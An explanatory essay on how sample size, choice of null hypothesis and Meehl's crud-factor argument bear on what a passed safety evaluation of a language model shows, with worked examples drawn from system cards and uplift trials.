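# How sample size affects what a passed non-inferiority or threshold test of a model shows

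## What it means for a model to pass a statistical test

Developers usually test a new language model for harmful behaviour before releasing it. They give it prompts that invite harmful answers, count how often it gives one, and compare the count with an earlier model's or with a fixed limit. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a vendor's research lab, every major AI laboratory now publishes such evaluations, and regulators have begun to rely on them. The prompts are only a sample of what people might ask, so the result depends partly on chance. A statistical test is a rule, fixed in advance, that accounts for chance in deciding which results count as a pass.

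If one model passes its test on 500 prompts and another passes on 50,000, the second pass is not necessarily better evidence of safety. More data reduces the role of luck, but Paul Meehl's *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967) argues that for one common kind of test, a larger sample makes success weaker support for the theory behind it. Whether a larger sample makes a pass stronger evidence depends on which hypothesis the test was designed to reject and what people want to conclude from the pass.

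### The running example

Suppose a reference model, already in use, has a harm rate of 5%, meaning it answers 5% of test prompts harmfully. The developer wants to replace it with a candidate model whose harm rate is unknown, and tests each model on its own set of n independently chosen prompts.

A developer wants to know how a model behaves beyond the questions in the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, treats those questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. The true difference, written d, is the candidate's harm rate minus the reference model's over that whole population, so a positive d means that the candidate is worse. The test yields only an estimate of d. If the reference model gives 25 harmful answers in 500 and the candidate gives 33, the observed difference is 1.6 percentage points,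 but d could easily be zero or 3 points. Sampling error is the gap between the observed and true differences that arises from which questions happened to be drawn. Models that choose their words partly at random add more random variation. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

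The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For one model with harm rate p it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For the difference between two independent results the squared errors add, so with both harm rates near 5%:

standard error of the difference = √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / n)

The error is about 1.4 percentage points at n = 500 and 0.14 points at n = 50,000. It shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so a hundred times as many prompts makes it ten times smaller.

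The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, which is often untrue in real evaluations. If both models answer the same prompts, Miller recommends comparing them prompt by prompt, which usually shrinks the standard error because models tend to do badly on the same questions. Prompts that come in related groups increase the standard error. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions per passage, it was about three times as large when the calculation accounted for the grouping.

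A confidence interval is a range calculated from the estimate and its standard error. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, and the 90% interval extends 1.645. With 33 harmful answers against 25 on 500 prompts, the 90% interval for d runs from about −0.7 to 3.9 points. With the same percentages on 50,000 prompts (3,300 harmful answers against 2,500), it runs from about 1.4 to 1.8. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the 90% is the share of such intervals that would contain the true value over many valid studies, while any one interval either contains it or doesn't.

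### What the test tries to reject

Every test has a null hypothesis, the hypothesis that the developer tries to reject. It is often "no difference", but it can also be a difference of some other size or a range of differences, such as "the candidate is no worse than the reference". The developer rejects the null hypothesis if the data would be surprising enough were it true.

The significance level, or alpha, is the highest probability of rejecting the null when the null is true. Here it is 5%, and the test is one-sided, so only differences in one direction count against the null. With 500 prompts per model, the developer rejects "no worse" when the observed difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 2.3 points. With 50,000 prompts per model, the cut-off falls to 0.23 points.

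A test can also err by failing to reject a null that is false. Power is the probability of rejecting the null when a specific alternative is true, so it depends on the alternative chosen. If the candidate is really 2 points worse, the test rejects "no worse" only about 42% of the time on 500 prompts, but almost always on 50,000. Miller uses power to plan the size of an evaluation. Under his assumptions about how scores vary, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time at a two-sided 5% level requires 969 questions.

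A 5% significance level describes how often a test would reject over many uses in which the null hypothesis was true, not the chance that a given rejection is wrong. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* covered 55 studies of how people interpret such results and found widespread misunderstandings, including among people with advanced statistical training. People who write safety reports probably have similar misunderstandings.

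### Four pass rules

Developers can use "pass" for quite different outcomes. Four rules cover most cases. In these rules, m is the margin, the largest worsening that the developer declares acceptable before the test.

| Pass rule | Null hypothesis | The candidate passes if the test |
|---|---|---|
| No significant worsening found | The candidate is no worse than the reference (d ≤ 0) | fails to reject the null |
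| Significantly better (superiority test) | The candidate is no better than the reference (d ≥ 0) | rejects the null |
| Not worse by the margin (non-inferiority test) | The candidate is worse by the margin or more (d ≥ m) | rejects the null |
| Below an absolute limit (threshold test) | The candidate's harm rate is at or above the limit | rejects the null |

Under the rule in the top row, the candidate passes by default and fails only if the data provide enough evidence against it, whereas the other three rules fail it by default and require enough evidence in its favor to pass.

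Non-inferiority tests come from medicine, where a new drug may be worth having even if it is slightly less effective than the old one. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, remark that the null hypothesis "seems backwards", because it is that a difference exists, whereas one expects a null hypothesis to be that there is none. A closely related problem to the developer's appears in the European Medicines Agency's consultation draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which uses the term "non-inferior safety" for showing that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. In the running example, the margin is 2 percentage points. Choosing a margin is a separate and harder problem.

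The same guideline explains these comparisons through the position of a single confidence interval, which is the easiest way to keep them apart. Adapted to harm rates, where lower is better, a superiority test is passed when the whole interval for d lies below zero, and a non-inferiority test when the whole interval lies below the margin. (The agency uses 95% intervals, which give a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. The 5% level used here goes with the 90% interval.)

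With an observed difference of 1.6 points on 500 prompts, the interval runs from −0.7 to 3.9. It includes zero, so the developer has found no significant worsening and the candidate passes the first rule. It also extends well past the 2-point margin, so the candidate fails the non-inferiority test. With the same percentages on 50,000 prompts, the interval runs from 1.4 to 1.8. The worsening is now significant, so the candidate fails the first rule, but it is clearly smaller than the margin, so the candidate passes the non-inferiority test. The candidate fails the superiority test at both sample sizes. Schumi and Wittes describe the same situation in a drug trial with a margin of 3, where the interval puts the new drug between 1.5 and 2.7 units behind the old one. The drug is both "non-inferior" and "inferior", and these results are consistent because the two terms come from tests of different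 null hypotheses.

The threshold test needs no second model. Kaur warns against judging it by the standards used for comparing models, because it is often easier to set an upper limit on one model's harm rate than to detect a difference between two. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If one model's harm rate is 0.5% and another's is 1%, a developer using AdvBench has only a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference. Kaur still finds the set large enough to support a claim about a single model's rate at that level.

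### How far a pass should move a belief

One number expresses the weight of a pass as evidence. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the probability of passing if the claim is true, divided by the probability of passing if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(pass if the claim is true) / P(pass if the claim is false)

A ratio of 1 means the pass is not evidence for either possibility, because it was equally likely under both. In a superiority test with 500 prompts per model, a candidate that is really 2 points better passes about 42% of the time, and one that is exactly as harmful as the reference passes 5% of the time, so the ratio is a little over 8. After a pass, someone who started at even odds should put the odds at about 8 to 1 in favor of the improvement, but someone who started at 10 to 1 against it should still lean slightly against it.

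Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, propose that researchers report power divided by alpha when they present the design of an experiment. At a 5% significance level, this ratio is 5 for a test with 25% power, 15 for one with 75% power, and at most 20. Their proposal is for tests of a null that names a single value, such as a difference of exactly zero, so applying it to a null that covers a range, such as "no better", takes some care.

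The claim usually covers a range too. "The candidate is better" is true if d is −3 points and true if d is −0.01 points. In the latter case the candidate on 500 prompts is hardly more likely to pass than an equal model would be, and the ratio is close to 1. So a likelihood ratio for a pass always compares two particular values of d, or two weighted mixtures of values, and a report that gives the ratio without them has left out half of the information. Kaur supplies a case in which the ratio is small even though the result looks perfect. A model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts has produced a result only 1.3 times as probable if its harm rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. (Kaur puts the riskier hypothesis on top and so reports the figure as 0.77.)

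### The bare pass and the result behind it

The reasoning above uses only the fact that the model passed. Usually the developer also knows the observed difference, its interval and the P value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null and all the test's other assumptions were true. For 33 harmful answers against 25, the one-sided P value under the null of "no worse" is about 0.12. Bayarri and colleagues acknowledge that power divided by alpha is the right ratio only for someone who knows nothing except that the test rejected the null, and that the right ratio changes once the P value is available.

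The same experiment can seem to give strong evidence for opposite conclusions, depending on whether one uses the exact result or only the fact that the test rejected. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2017), in *Frequentstein's Bride*, considers a test with a standard error of 1 and a cut-off of 1.96, which corresponds to a one-sided alpha of 2.5%. If the true value is 4.96, the test has 99.9% power, so rejection alone favours 4.96 over zero by 40 to 1. But a result of exactly 1.96 is closer to zero than to 4.96, and comparing its probability density under the two values favours zero by about 13 to 1.

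Carlos Ungil, replying under Mayo's post, objected that the ratio was meant for judging an experiment before the data arrive, and that a particular outcome is no argument against it. His objection is reasonable for planning, but it does not help someone reading a finished safety report. That reader should use the most specific result available and rely on the pass alone only when the developer publishes nothing else. Developers may often publish nothing else. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found just one measure for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both harmful results and trials.

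### From a number to "the model is safe"

"The true difference is below 2 points" is a statistical claim about a population of prompts and a way of scoring answers, and an interval can support it directly. "The safety training worked" and "the model is safe" are substantive claims that go well beyond it. Meehl drew this distinction for psychology, where a theory about unconscious mental processes, for example, contains far more than the prediction that one group will score higher than another. He thought that even researchers who knew the difference tended to treat a tiny P value as strong support for the theory.

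It is easy to make the same mistake with models. A candidate might give fewer harmful answers because its safety training worked, because it refuses more requests of every kind, or because its training data included some of the test prompts. In all three cases, a superiority test can reject the null hypothesis that the candidate is no better. Kaur argues that this result supports a claim about safety in use only if the test prompts represent those the model will receive after release, and its good behaviour extends beyond the particular wordings in the test.

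A test can count a different unit from the one that matters most to users. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, in which 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give the total number of such responses. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which matters most to users because they receive responses.

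Drug regulators formally separate the statistical result from the decision on a drug. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft, rejecting the null hypothesis at a margin fixed in advance is not enough for a favourable decision on the drug's benefits and risks. Assessors must also weigh all the efficacy and safety results, along with the strengths and weaknesses of the trial.

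## Passing because no difference was found

When a test finds no significant worsening, the candidate may be no worse than the reference model, or the test may have had too few samples to detect that the candidate is worse.

### Why small tests are easier to pass

The candidate fails only if it looks more than 1.645 standard errors worse, so its chance of passing depends on the true difference d and the standard error of the difference, SE:

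P(pass) = Φ(1.645 − d/SE)

Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. When d is zero, the candidate passes with probability Φ(1.645), or 95%, at every sample size. When the candidate is truly 2 points worse, that probability depends heavily on sample size. With 100 prompts per model, the standard error is 3.1 points, so d/SE is 0.65 and the candidate passes with probability Φ(0.996), or 84%.

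| Prompts per model | Observed worsening needed to fail | Chance of passing if 0.2 points worse | Chance of passing if 2 points worse | Likelihood ratio of a pass, "no worse" against "2 points worse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1 points | 94% | 84% | 1.1 |
| 500 | 2.3 points | 93% | 58% | 1.6 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 91% | 10% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 84% | almost none | very large |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | almost none | almost none | very large |

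These figures use a 5% harm rate for both models when calculating the standard error. Using 7% for the worse candidate raises its chance of passing to 62% on 500 prompts and 15% on 2,000. The likelihood ratio on 2,000 prompts then drops to about 6.

Under this rule, a slightly worse candidate is more likely to pass when the sample is small. A developer who suspects such a difference therefore has the best chance of a pass with the smallest test that anyone will accept. A tight budget or a shortage of good prompts has the same effect, even when nobody is dishonest.

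So a larger sample also makes this kind of pass stronger evidence. Someone who starts at even odds between "no worse" and "2 points worse" should be only about 53% confident in "no worse" after a pass on 100 prompts, but about 90% confident after a pass on 2,000. A pass is weaker evidence against a smaller difference. On 2,000 prompts, an equal candidate passes 95% of the time and one that is 0.2 points worse passes 91% of the time, so a pass hardly distinguishes them.

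### The rule in published safety reports

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), describes an August update to ChatGPT. It compares the new GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaces, and uses "performs comparably" to mean "no statistically significant difference". Each score is the share of deliberately difficult conversations in which the model produced nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow. On extremism, the score fell from 0.943 to 0.906, so violations rose from 5.7% to 9.4% of conversations, but OpenAI still counted the two models as comparable.

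The card's table of scores doesn't give the number of conversations, but all six extremism scores match 50, 49 or 48 out of 53, which suggests a set of 53. If the set did hold 53 conversations, the new model had five violations and the old one three. The 90% interval for the difference then runs from about 5 points better to 12 points worse for the new model, which is weak support for "comparable".

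In the same card, the score on conversations about eating disorders with users under 18 rose from 0.635 to 0.808, and OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences there either. A gap that size would be significant in an ordinary two-sided test with about 50 independent conversations per model. A test that could not confirm a 17-point improvement would probably have missed a 17-point drop too.

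OpenAI released the model despite a statistically significant regression on self-harm in simulated conversations, from 0.967 to 0.901, noting that experiments with live users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes regressions on graphic violence and violent illicit behaviour as having "low statistical significance". Readers cannot tell from that phrase whether the regressions were small or the tests used too few examples.

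### When a large test fails a harmless change

With a million prompts per model, the standard error is 0.03 points. A candidate whose harm rate is 5.2% instead of 5% will then almost certainly fail, although it gives only two more harmful answers per thousand prompts. The developer may have good reason to accept that increase, for instance if the candidate is much better at recognising users in distress, but the rule doesn't allow for this judgement. In effect, the sample size sets the rule's margin. The candidate can pass with a measured harm rate up to 5 points worse on 100 prompts, but only 0.05 points worse on a million.

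A developer can run into this problem with far fewer prompts if both models answer the same ones. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for developers who have modified a model to make it cheaper to run and want to know whether its accuracy fell. The test ignores every question that both models got right or both got wrong. If the models are equally accurate, each should get about half of the remaining questions right, as in a series of coin tosses, so the modified model counts as degraded if it gets sufficiently fewer than half right.

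The standard error under this null hypothesis is √(f/N), where N is the number of questions and f is the share on which the models disagree. With typical accuracy near 50% and disagreement near 10%, this is less than half the standard error for independent samples. In the running example, if the two models disagreed on 3% of a shared set of 500 prompts, a candidate 2 points worse would pass about 17% of the time instead of 58%. The number of prompts alone is therefore a poor guide to what a test can detect. Questions on which the models always agree don't add to the test's power, and Kübler and colleagues recommend removing them.

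They report that their method can confidently identify accuracy drops of 0.3% as real. They also criticise earlier work for calling differences of up to 2% negligible without considering the estimation error. That criticism is fair if the question is whether the model got worse at all, but a test of "no difference" cannot show whether a real drop of 0.3% matters.

### A trial in which few people succeeded

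Developers also worry that a model might help people do dangerous things they could not otherwise do. Researchers call this help "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. The null hypothesis is that the model gives no help, so people can easily mistake a non-significant result for evidence that it gives none.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%; one-sided P = 0.759). The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the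 result is compatible with both a large reduction in success and more than a doubling.

Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five laboratory tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the Bayesian model, was 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a drop of a quarter, no effect, and a doubling. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it shows how little the non-significant result had ruled out.

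The trial recruited enough people under its original plan. The researchers had expected completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, an odds ratio of about 2.9, and about 75 people per group gave them 90% power to detect that. But far fewer people than expected succeeded in either group. At the completion rate they actually saw, they calculate that the trial had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 and only 36% to detect an odds ratio of 2. At the nominal 5% level, a non-significant result was thus only about 1.5 times as probable if language models made no difference as if they doubled the odds of success. When the outcome is rare, whether it is a completed task or a harmful answer, the number of times it occurs limits a test more than the sample size does.

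In cell culture, one of the individual tasks, whether a difference was found depended on the cut-off for significance. Of the people with language models, 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and the P value of 0.059 was just short of significance. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant, with a P value of 0.025.

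These results are for models from mid-2025, and the newest in the trial came out that August. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk.

### Which error to guard against

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for uplift studies based on the harm each kind of error would do. Missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they ask for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. When a result is not significant, they ask for an equivalence test to show that the effect lies within limits fixed in advance. The studies they review fall well short of this. Some had as few as eight participants per condition, and in one, people using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

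With 95% power and a 5% significance level, a non-significant result is 19 times as probable if there is no effect as if the effect is the size the researchers planned for. How much such a result shows therefore depends on the effect they chose. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect of concern. The novice trial is quite informative about an effect that large, because its interval for the main outcome has an upper limit of 2.62 and a fivefold increase would almost certainly have produced a significant result. The same trial shows very little if a doubling would already be worrying.

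Other advice for the same kind of study conflicts with this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new claims that AI has had an effect, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. That is sensible for someone who wants to announce an effect, but if "no significant effect" counts as a pass, a stricter level makes passing easier. In the running example, a candidate that is 2 points worse would pass a test on 2,000 prompts 37% of the time at the 0.005 level, compared with 10% at the 0.05 level. Corrections for testing many outcomes also make passing easier, which is why Vaccaro and colleagues want them to be lenient. But leniency also means that more candidates fail wrongly. A candidate no worse than the reference, tested on eight independent categories of harm at the 0.05 level each,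 would fail at least one about a third of the time. For a safety test this seems the better error to make, because the developer can rerun a failed category with more prompts, whereas nobody follows up a worsening that went unnoticed.

The guidelines also recommend reporting exact P values, effect sizes and intervals instead of the labels "significant" and "non-significant", which would avoid much of the conflict. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and rejects statistical power and formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies. It argues that volunteers differ too much in aptitude and motivation, that outcomes are too hard to measure, and that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. These are good reasons to describe in detail what participants did, but finding no effect in such a study is not reassuring, because variable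 participants and noisy outcomes make a real effect easier to miss.

### When a null result is informative

Defenders of the rule can reply that a null result from a well-powered test is evidence against a worsening, because the test would very probably have detected one. This is correct for worsenings at least as large as the one the test had high power to detect, and the required power can be calculated.

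In the running example, 95% power to detect a 2-point worsening takes about 2,570 prompts per model. The standard error is then 0.61 points, and the candidate fails if its observed worsening is more than 1 point. The worst result that still passes is an observed worsening of 1 point, with a 90% interval from 0 to 2 points. Any candidate that passes would therefore also pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. A test is usually called well-powered at 80% power, the level Miller used in his planning example. That takes only about 1,470 prompts per model, but a candidate can then pass with an interval that reaches 2.6 points, so a pass does not always rule out the 2-point worsening that the developer was worried about.

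The planned power also has to rest on correct assumptions. The novice trial was designed to have 90% power, but its assumptions about completion rates turned out to be wrong. After the test, the interval is a better guide than the planned power because it reflects the observed results.

Even a precise null result is weak evidence for a claim if the measurement would have come out the same had the claim been false. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) discusses studies that give language models human personality questionnaires and find no significant difference between the average scores of models and people. Human averages lie near the middle of the five-point scale. A model that gives the same answer to every question also scores near the middle, because some questions are scored in reverse. More responses would make the estimates of both averages more precise, but a match between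 them still wouldn't show whether the model has a human-like personality or tends to repeat one answer.

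## Passing by scoring better than a reference: Meehl's argument about large samples

In a superiority test the candidate fails by default, so testing on very few prompts no longer helps a developer pass. If an ineffective safety method left the harm rate exactly the same, more prompts could only make a pass stronger evidence, because its likelihood ratio would be power divided by alpha, which rises with the sample size to a maximum of 20.

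Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, argued that even ineffective treatments almost always make some difference. If he was right, a test with a very large sample will count many irrelevant differences as passes, and even a completely false theory can pass repeatedly.

### Meehl's premises

Meehl starts from the claim that a difference of exactly zero almost never occurs in psychology. Anything a psychologist measures has many causes, and two groups would have identical averages only if every cause were equal in both groups or the inequalities happened to cancel out. His deliberately odd example is the relationship between the religion of a child's father and how fast the child names colours. Religion is correlated with social class, and class is correlated with vocabulary and the wish to please teachers, so religion and colour-naming speed are almost certainly related, however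 slightly.

He and his colleague David Lykken had data to support this. More than 55,000 high school seniors in Minnesota had answered questions on 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, and 91% of the pairs of variables were significantly related. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, gives the totals as 57,000 students and 92% of 990 pairs. If none of the variables had been related, only about 50 pairs would have been significant at the 5% level.

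The next premise is that most theories in psychology predict only that one group will score higher than another, not by how much. If the difference is never zero, one of the two directions must be correct, and a guess will be right half the time. Meehl imagines one urn containing every theory in some field and another containing every possible experiment. Someone draws one of each at random and declares that the theory predicts a higher score for the experimental group. The prediction is right half the time, even though the theory has nothing to do with the experiment.

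In a small experiment this worthless theory usually fails, because the test misses most small differences. As power increases, the test misses fewer of them. With perfect power it detects any difference that exists, and the worthless theory passes with probability 1/2. Meehl compares this to a meteorological theory that succeeds by predicting rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

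Meehl's 1990 paper estimates how often a worthless theory would pass with ordinary sample sizes. Suppose the variables in some field have an average correlation of 0.30, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. If a researcher splits people into a high and a low group on one variable and compares their scores on another, the groups will differ by about half a standard deviation. With 37 people per group, a typical number in the journals Meehl looked through, the test has about a 64% chance of detecting this difference. Half of those detections will be in the predicted direction, so a theory with no truth in it has about one chance in three of passing, while the researcher thinks the risk is 5%.

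Theories in psychology have not become much more precise since Meehl wrote. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* reports that, in one of its samples, 72% of the studies predicted the direction of an effect and none predicted its size.

Paul Meehl opens his paper by contrasting how physicists and psychologists test theories. A theory in physics usually predicts a number, and physicists test the theory by trying to reject that number. More precise measurement narrows the range of results that agree with the theory, so a false theory is less likely to survive. Psychologists try to reject "no difference", which few of them believed in the first place, and more precise measurement makes it easier to reject. In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) illustrates the physicists' approach with astronomy.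 With enough data, astronomers rejected Copernicus's circular orbits and later Kepler's ellipses, and they learned something each time.

### A safety method that does nothing

Suppose the candidate in the running example is the reference model with a new safety method added. Suppose also that the developer claims the method cuts the harm rate by 2 points, from 5% to 3%, but the method does nothing. The candidate will still differ a little from the reference, because the developer had to train it further, and training changes many things besides the one intended. For illustration, assume these incidental changes shift the harm rate by a random amount, normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

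The observed difference then varies for two reasons, the incidental shift and sampling error, and their squares add:

standard deviation of the observed difference = √(SE² + 0.4²)

With 20,000 prompts per model, the standard error is 0.218 points, so the candidate passes if it scores at least 1.645 × 0.218 = 0.359 points better. The standard deviation of the observed difference is √(0.218² + 0.4²) = 0.456 points. The cut-off is therefore 0.359/0.456 = 0.787 standard deviations from zero, and an ineffective method passes with probability 1 − Φ(0.787), or about 22%. A method that cuts the rate by 2 points passes almost every time, so the likelihood ratio is about 1/0.216, or 4.6.

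| Prompts per model | Observed improvement needed to pass | Chance of passing if the method cuts harm by 2 points | Chance of passing if the method does nothing | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.27 points | 42% | 5.7% | 7.4 |
| 2,000 | 1.13 points | 90% | 7.7% | 12 |
| 20,000 | 0.36 points | almost 100% | 22% | 4.6 |
| 200,000 | 0.11 points | almost 100% | 39% | 2.6 |
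| 2,000,000 | 0.04 points | almost 100% | 46% | 2.2 |

(As before, the standard error assumes a harm rate of 5% for both models.)

The ratio rises to a peak at a little under 2,000 prompts per model, because up to that point extra prompts mostly help an effective method to pass. Beyond about 3,000, the effective method already passes nearly every time, and extra prompts mostly help the ineffective one. The ineffective method's chance of passing approaches 1/2, so the ratio approaches 2. Someone who starts at even odds should be about 92% confident in the method after a pass on 2,000 prompts, but only about 72% confident after a pass on 200,000.

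The size of the incidental shifts determines when the ratio starts to decline. With a standard deviation of 0.1 points instead of 0.4, the ratio is still about 15 at 20,000 prompts and falls to 5.7 at 200,000. For any standard deviation above zero, it approaches 2 as the number of prompts grows. With no incidental shifts, it would rise to 20 and stay there, so the argument depends on Meehl's first premise.

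### Is the difference ever exactly zero?

In some cases the true difference may be exactly zero. A reader replying to Gelman's post gave the example of a particle and its antiparticle, which have the same mass according to current physics. An unchanged copy of a model also has the same harm rate as the original. But a developer rarely needs a superiority test for an unchanged copy, and even a little extra training will probably change the answers to some prompts.

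A more serious objection is that Meehl's survey compared people as they were, including the differences in background that go with being, say, a Lutheran or a youngest child. Random assignment in an experiment breaks the link between group and background. In 1967 Meehl conceded that his reasoning was less convincing for true experiments but thought it still strong. He expected that, given a large enough sample, hungry people would name colours at a different speed from people who had just eaten, because hunger raises arousal and arousal affects almost everything. By 1990 he had retreated, exempting purely experimental studies from what he now called the "crud factor", the tendency of everything to correlate with everything. According to a footnote, Lykken and several graduate students thought him too cautious.

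*Null regions*, a paper on statistical inference, gives a reason to agree with Lykken. Even if the variable researchers intend to manipulate has no effect, the procedure they use to manipulate it may have one. Random assignment can't remove that effect, because it occurs only in the treated group.

A developer testing a model controls its training, as in an experiment, but draws only the prompts at random. The test compares one candidate with one reference, and the difference between them reflects everything that happened in that particular training run. Testing on a million more prompts would measure this difference more precisely but would not separate the training method's effect from the rest.

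To separate the method's effect from other shifts in the score, a developer could train several pairs of models, with and without the method, from different random starting points. Averaging over 16 independent pairs would reduce incidental shifts of 0.4 points to about 0.1. Averaging doesn't remove shifts that any further training would cause, so the comparison models would also need the same amount of further training on material with no safety purpose. This is expensive, but someone with a fixed budget who wants to know whether the method works should probably pay for more training runs before paying for a hundred times as many prompts.

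People also dispute how large the crud factor is. If it is tiny, one could avoid it by disregarding tiny effects. Meehl replied that it is often larger. In the Minnesota survey, 83% of Baptist students said they enjoyed dancing, against 68% of Lutherans. With about 25,000 people of each sex, 507 of the 550 items in a widely used personality questionnaire separated men from women, some by only a few percentage points but others by more than 30.

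Orben and Lakens (2020), in *Crud (Re)Defined*, observe that researchers often invoke the crud factor to dismiss small but significant effects, and that the concept is poorly understood. If nobody has measured the crud factor, a critic can dismiss any result by assuming the factor is just as large. Lykken (1968), in *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research*, wanted researchers to measure the typical size of such irrelevant relationships in each field and compare new findings against it. Psychologists would find this hard, but a model developer could get at least a rough figure by training a few models with changes unrelated to safety and recording how much the harm rate moves.

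### Does luck get the direction right only half the time?

Serlin and Lapsley (1985), in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, object that researchers derive the direction from the theory rather than assigning it at random, and that a theory totally without merit is an imaginary case. This is a fair description of how scientists work. But to judge how much a pass shows, we have to ask how often the candidate would pass if the claim were false, and that requires imagining a false claim, however sensible it seemed when someone proposed it.

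Meehl intended the two urns as a lower bound, and in 1990 he explained that the true figure is probably higher because researchers with false theories still have common sense. For example, desirable traits tend to go together, so anyone who predicts a positive correlation between two tests of ability will almost always be right, whatever their theory.

A developer has a similar advantage. Almost any cautious further training may make a model refuse a little more often. If such side effects lower the harm rate by 0.2 points on average, with the same spread of 0.4 points, a method whose supposed mechanism does nothing will pass on 200,000 prompts about 58% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass then falls from 2.6 to 1.7.

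Meehl also worried about pilot studies, which are small trial runs of an experiment. Researchers drop a line of work if the pilot shows no trend, and if it shows one, they choose a main sample large enough to make it significant. He described a "nightmare case" in which everyone does this with unlimited money, so that every worthless theory ends up well supported. Developers can easily come close to this case because they try many versions of a method before formally testing one. If a developer tries five ineffective versions, and each has an independent incidental shift that is equally likely to raise or lower the harm rate, the chance that at least one lowers it is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%. If the developer correctly identifies the best version and tests it with nearly perfect power, the likelihood ratio of the pass is about 1.03. Using entirely new prompts in the final test doesn't fix this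 problem, because the chosen version really is slightly less harmful.

Some critics reject the urns because nobody can list all possible theories and experiments, which they say makes probabilities about them meaningless. Meehl answered that the 5% significance level has the same problem, since it refers to an equally vague collection of tests that people might run. Anyone who makes this objection would also have to give up significance testing.

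### Better for the model, worse for the method

A pass still supports the statistical claim that the candidate has a lower harm rate than the reference. Under the table's assumptions, about 86% of ineffective candidates that pass on 2,000 prompts do have a lower harm rate, as do over 99% of those that pass on 200,000. The larger test is better at showing whether the candidate is less harmful, but passing it is weaker evidence that the safety method is the reason.

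Whether a developer needs to know what caused an improvement depends on the decision. A developer choosing between two finished models can use the less harmful one without knowing why it is better, though the improvement may be only a tenth of a point. But a developer who wants to publish the method or apply it to the next model needs to know that the method caused the improvement, because an incidental shift in one training run may go the other way in the next.

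So *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* goes too far in saying that this kind of testing leads to worse inference with large databases than with small ones. The claim is true of someone who takes the word "significant" to mean that a theory is correct. But a reader of Gelman's post argued that more data can make the test of even a directional prediction harder, provided the opposite direction is a serious possibility. If people suspect that the safety method backfires, a pass on a large sample counts heavily against that suspicion. A candidate that is 0.4 points worse passes about 1% of the time on 2,000 prompts and practically never on 200,000.

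A large sample also makes failure more informative. A method that really cuts the harm rate by 2 points would fail about 10% of the time on 2,000 prompts, so a developer could reasonably blame bad luck. On 20,000 prompts it would almost never fail, so a failure would come close to refuting the claimed effect. Meehl complained that psychologists reviewing a theory gave its successes and failures equal weight, even though a failed prediction, at least in a well-run experiment, is much stronger evidence against a theory than a success of this kind is for it.

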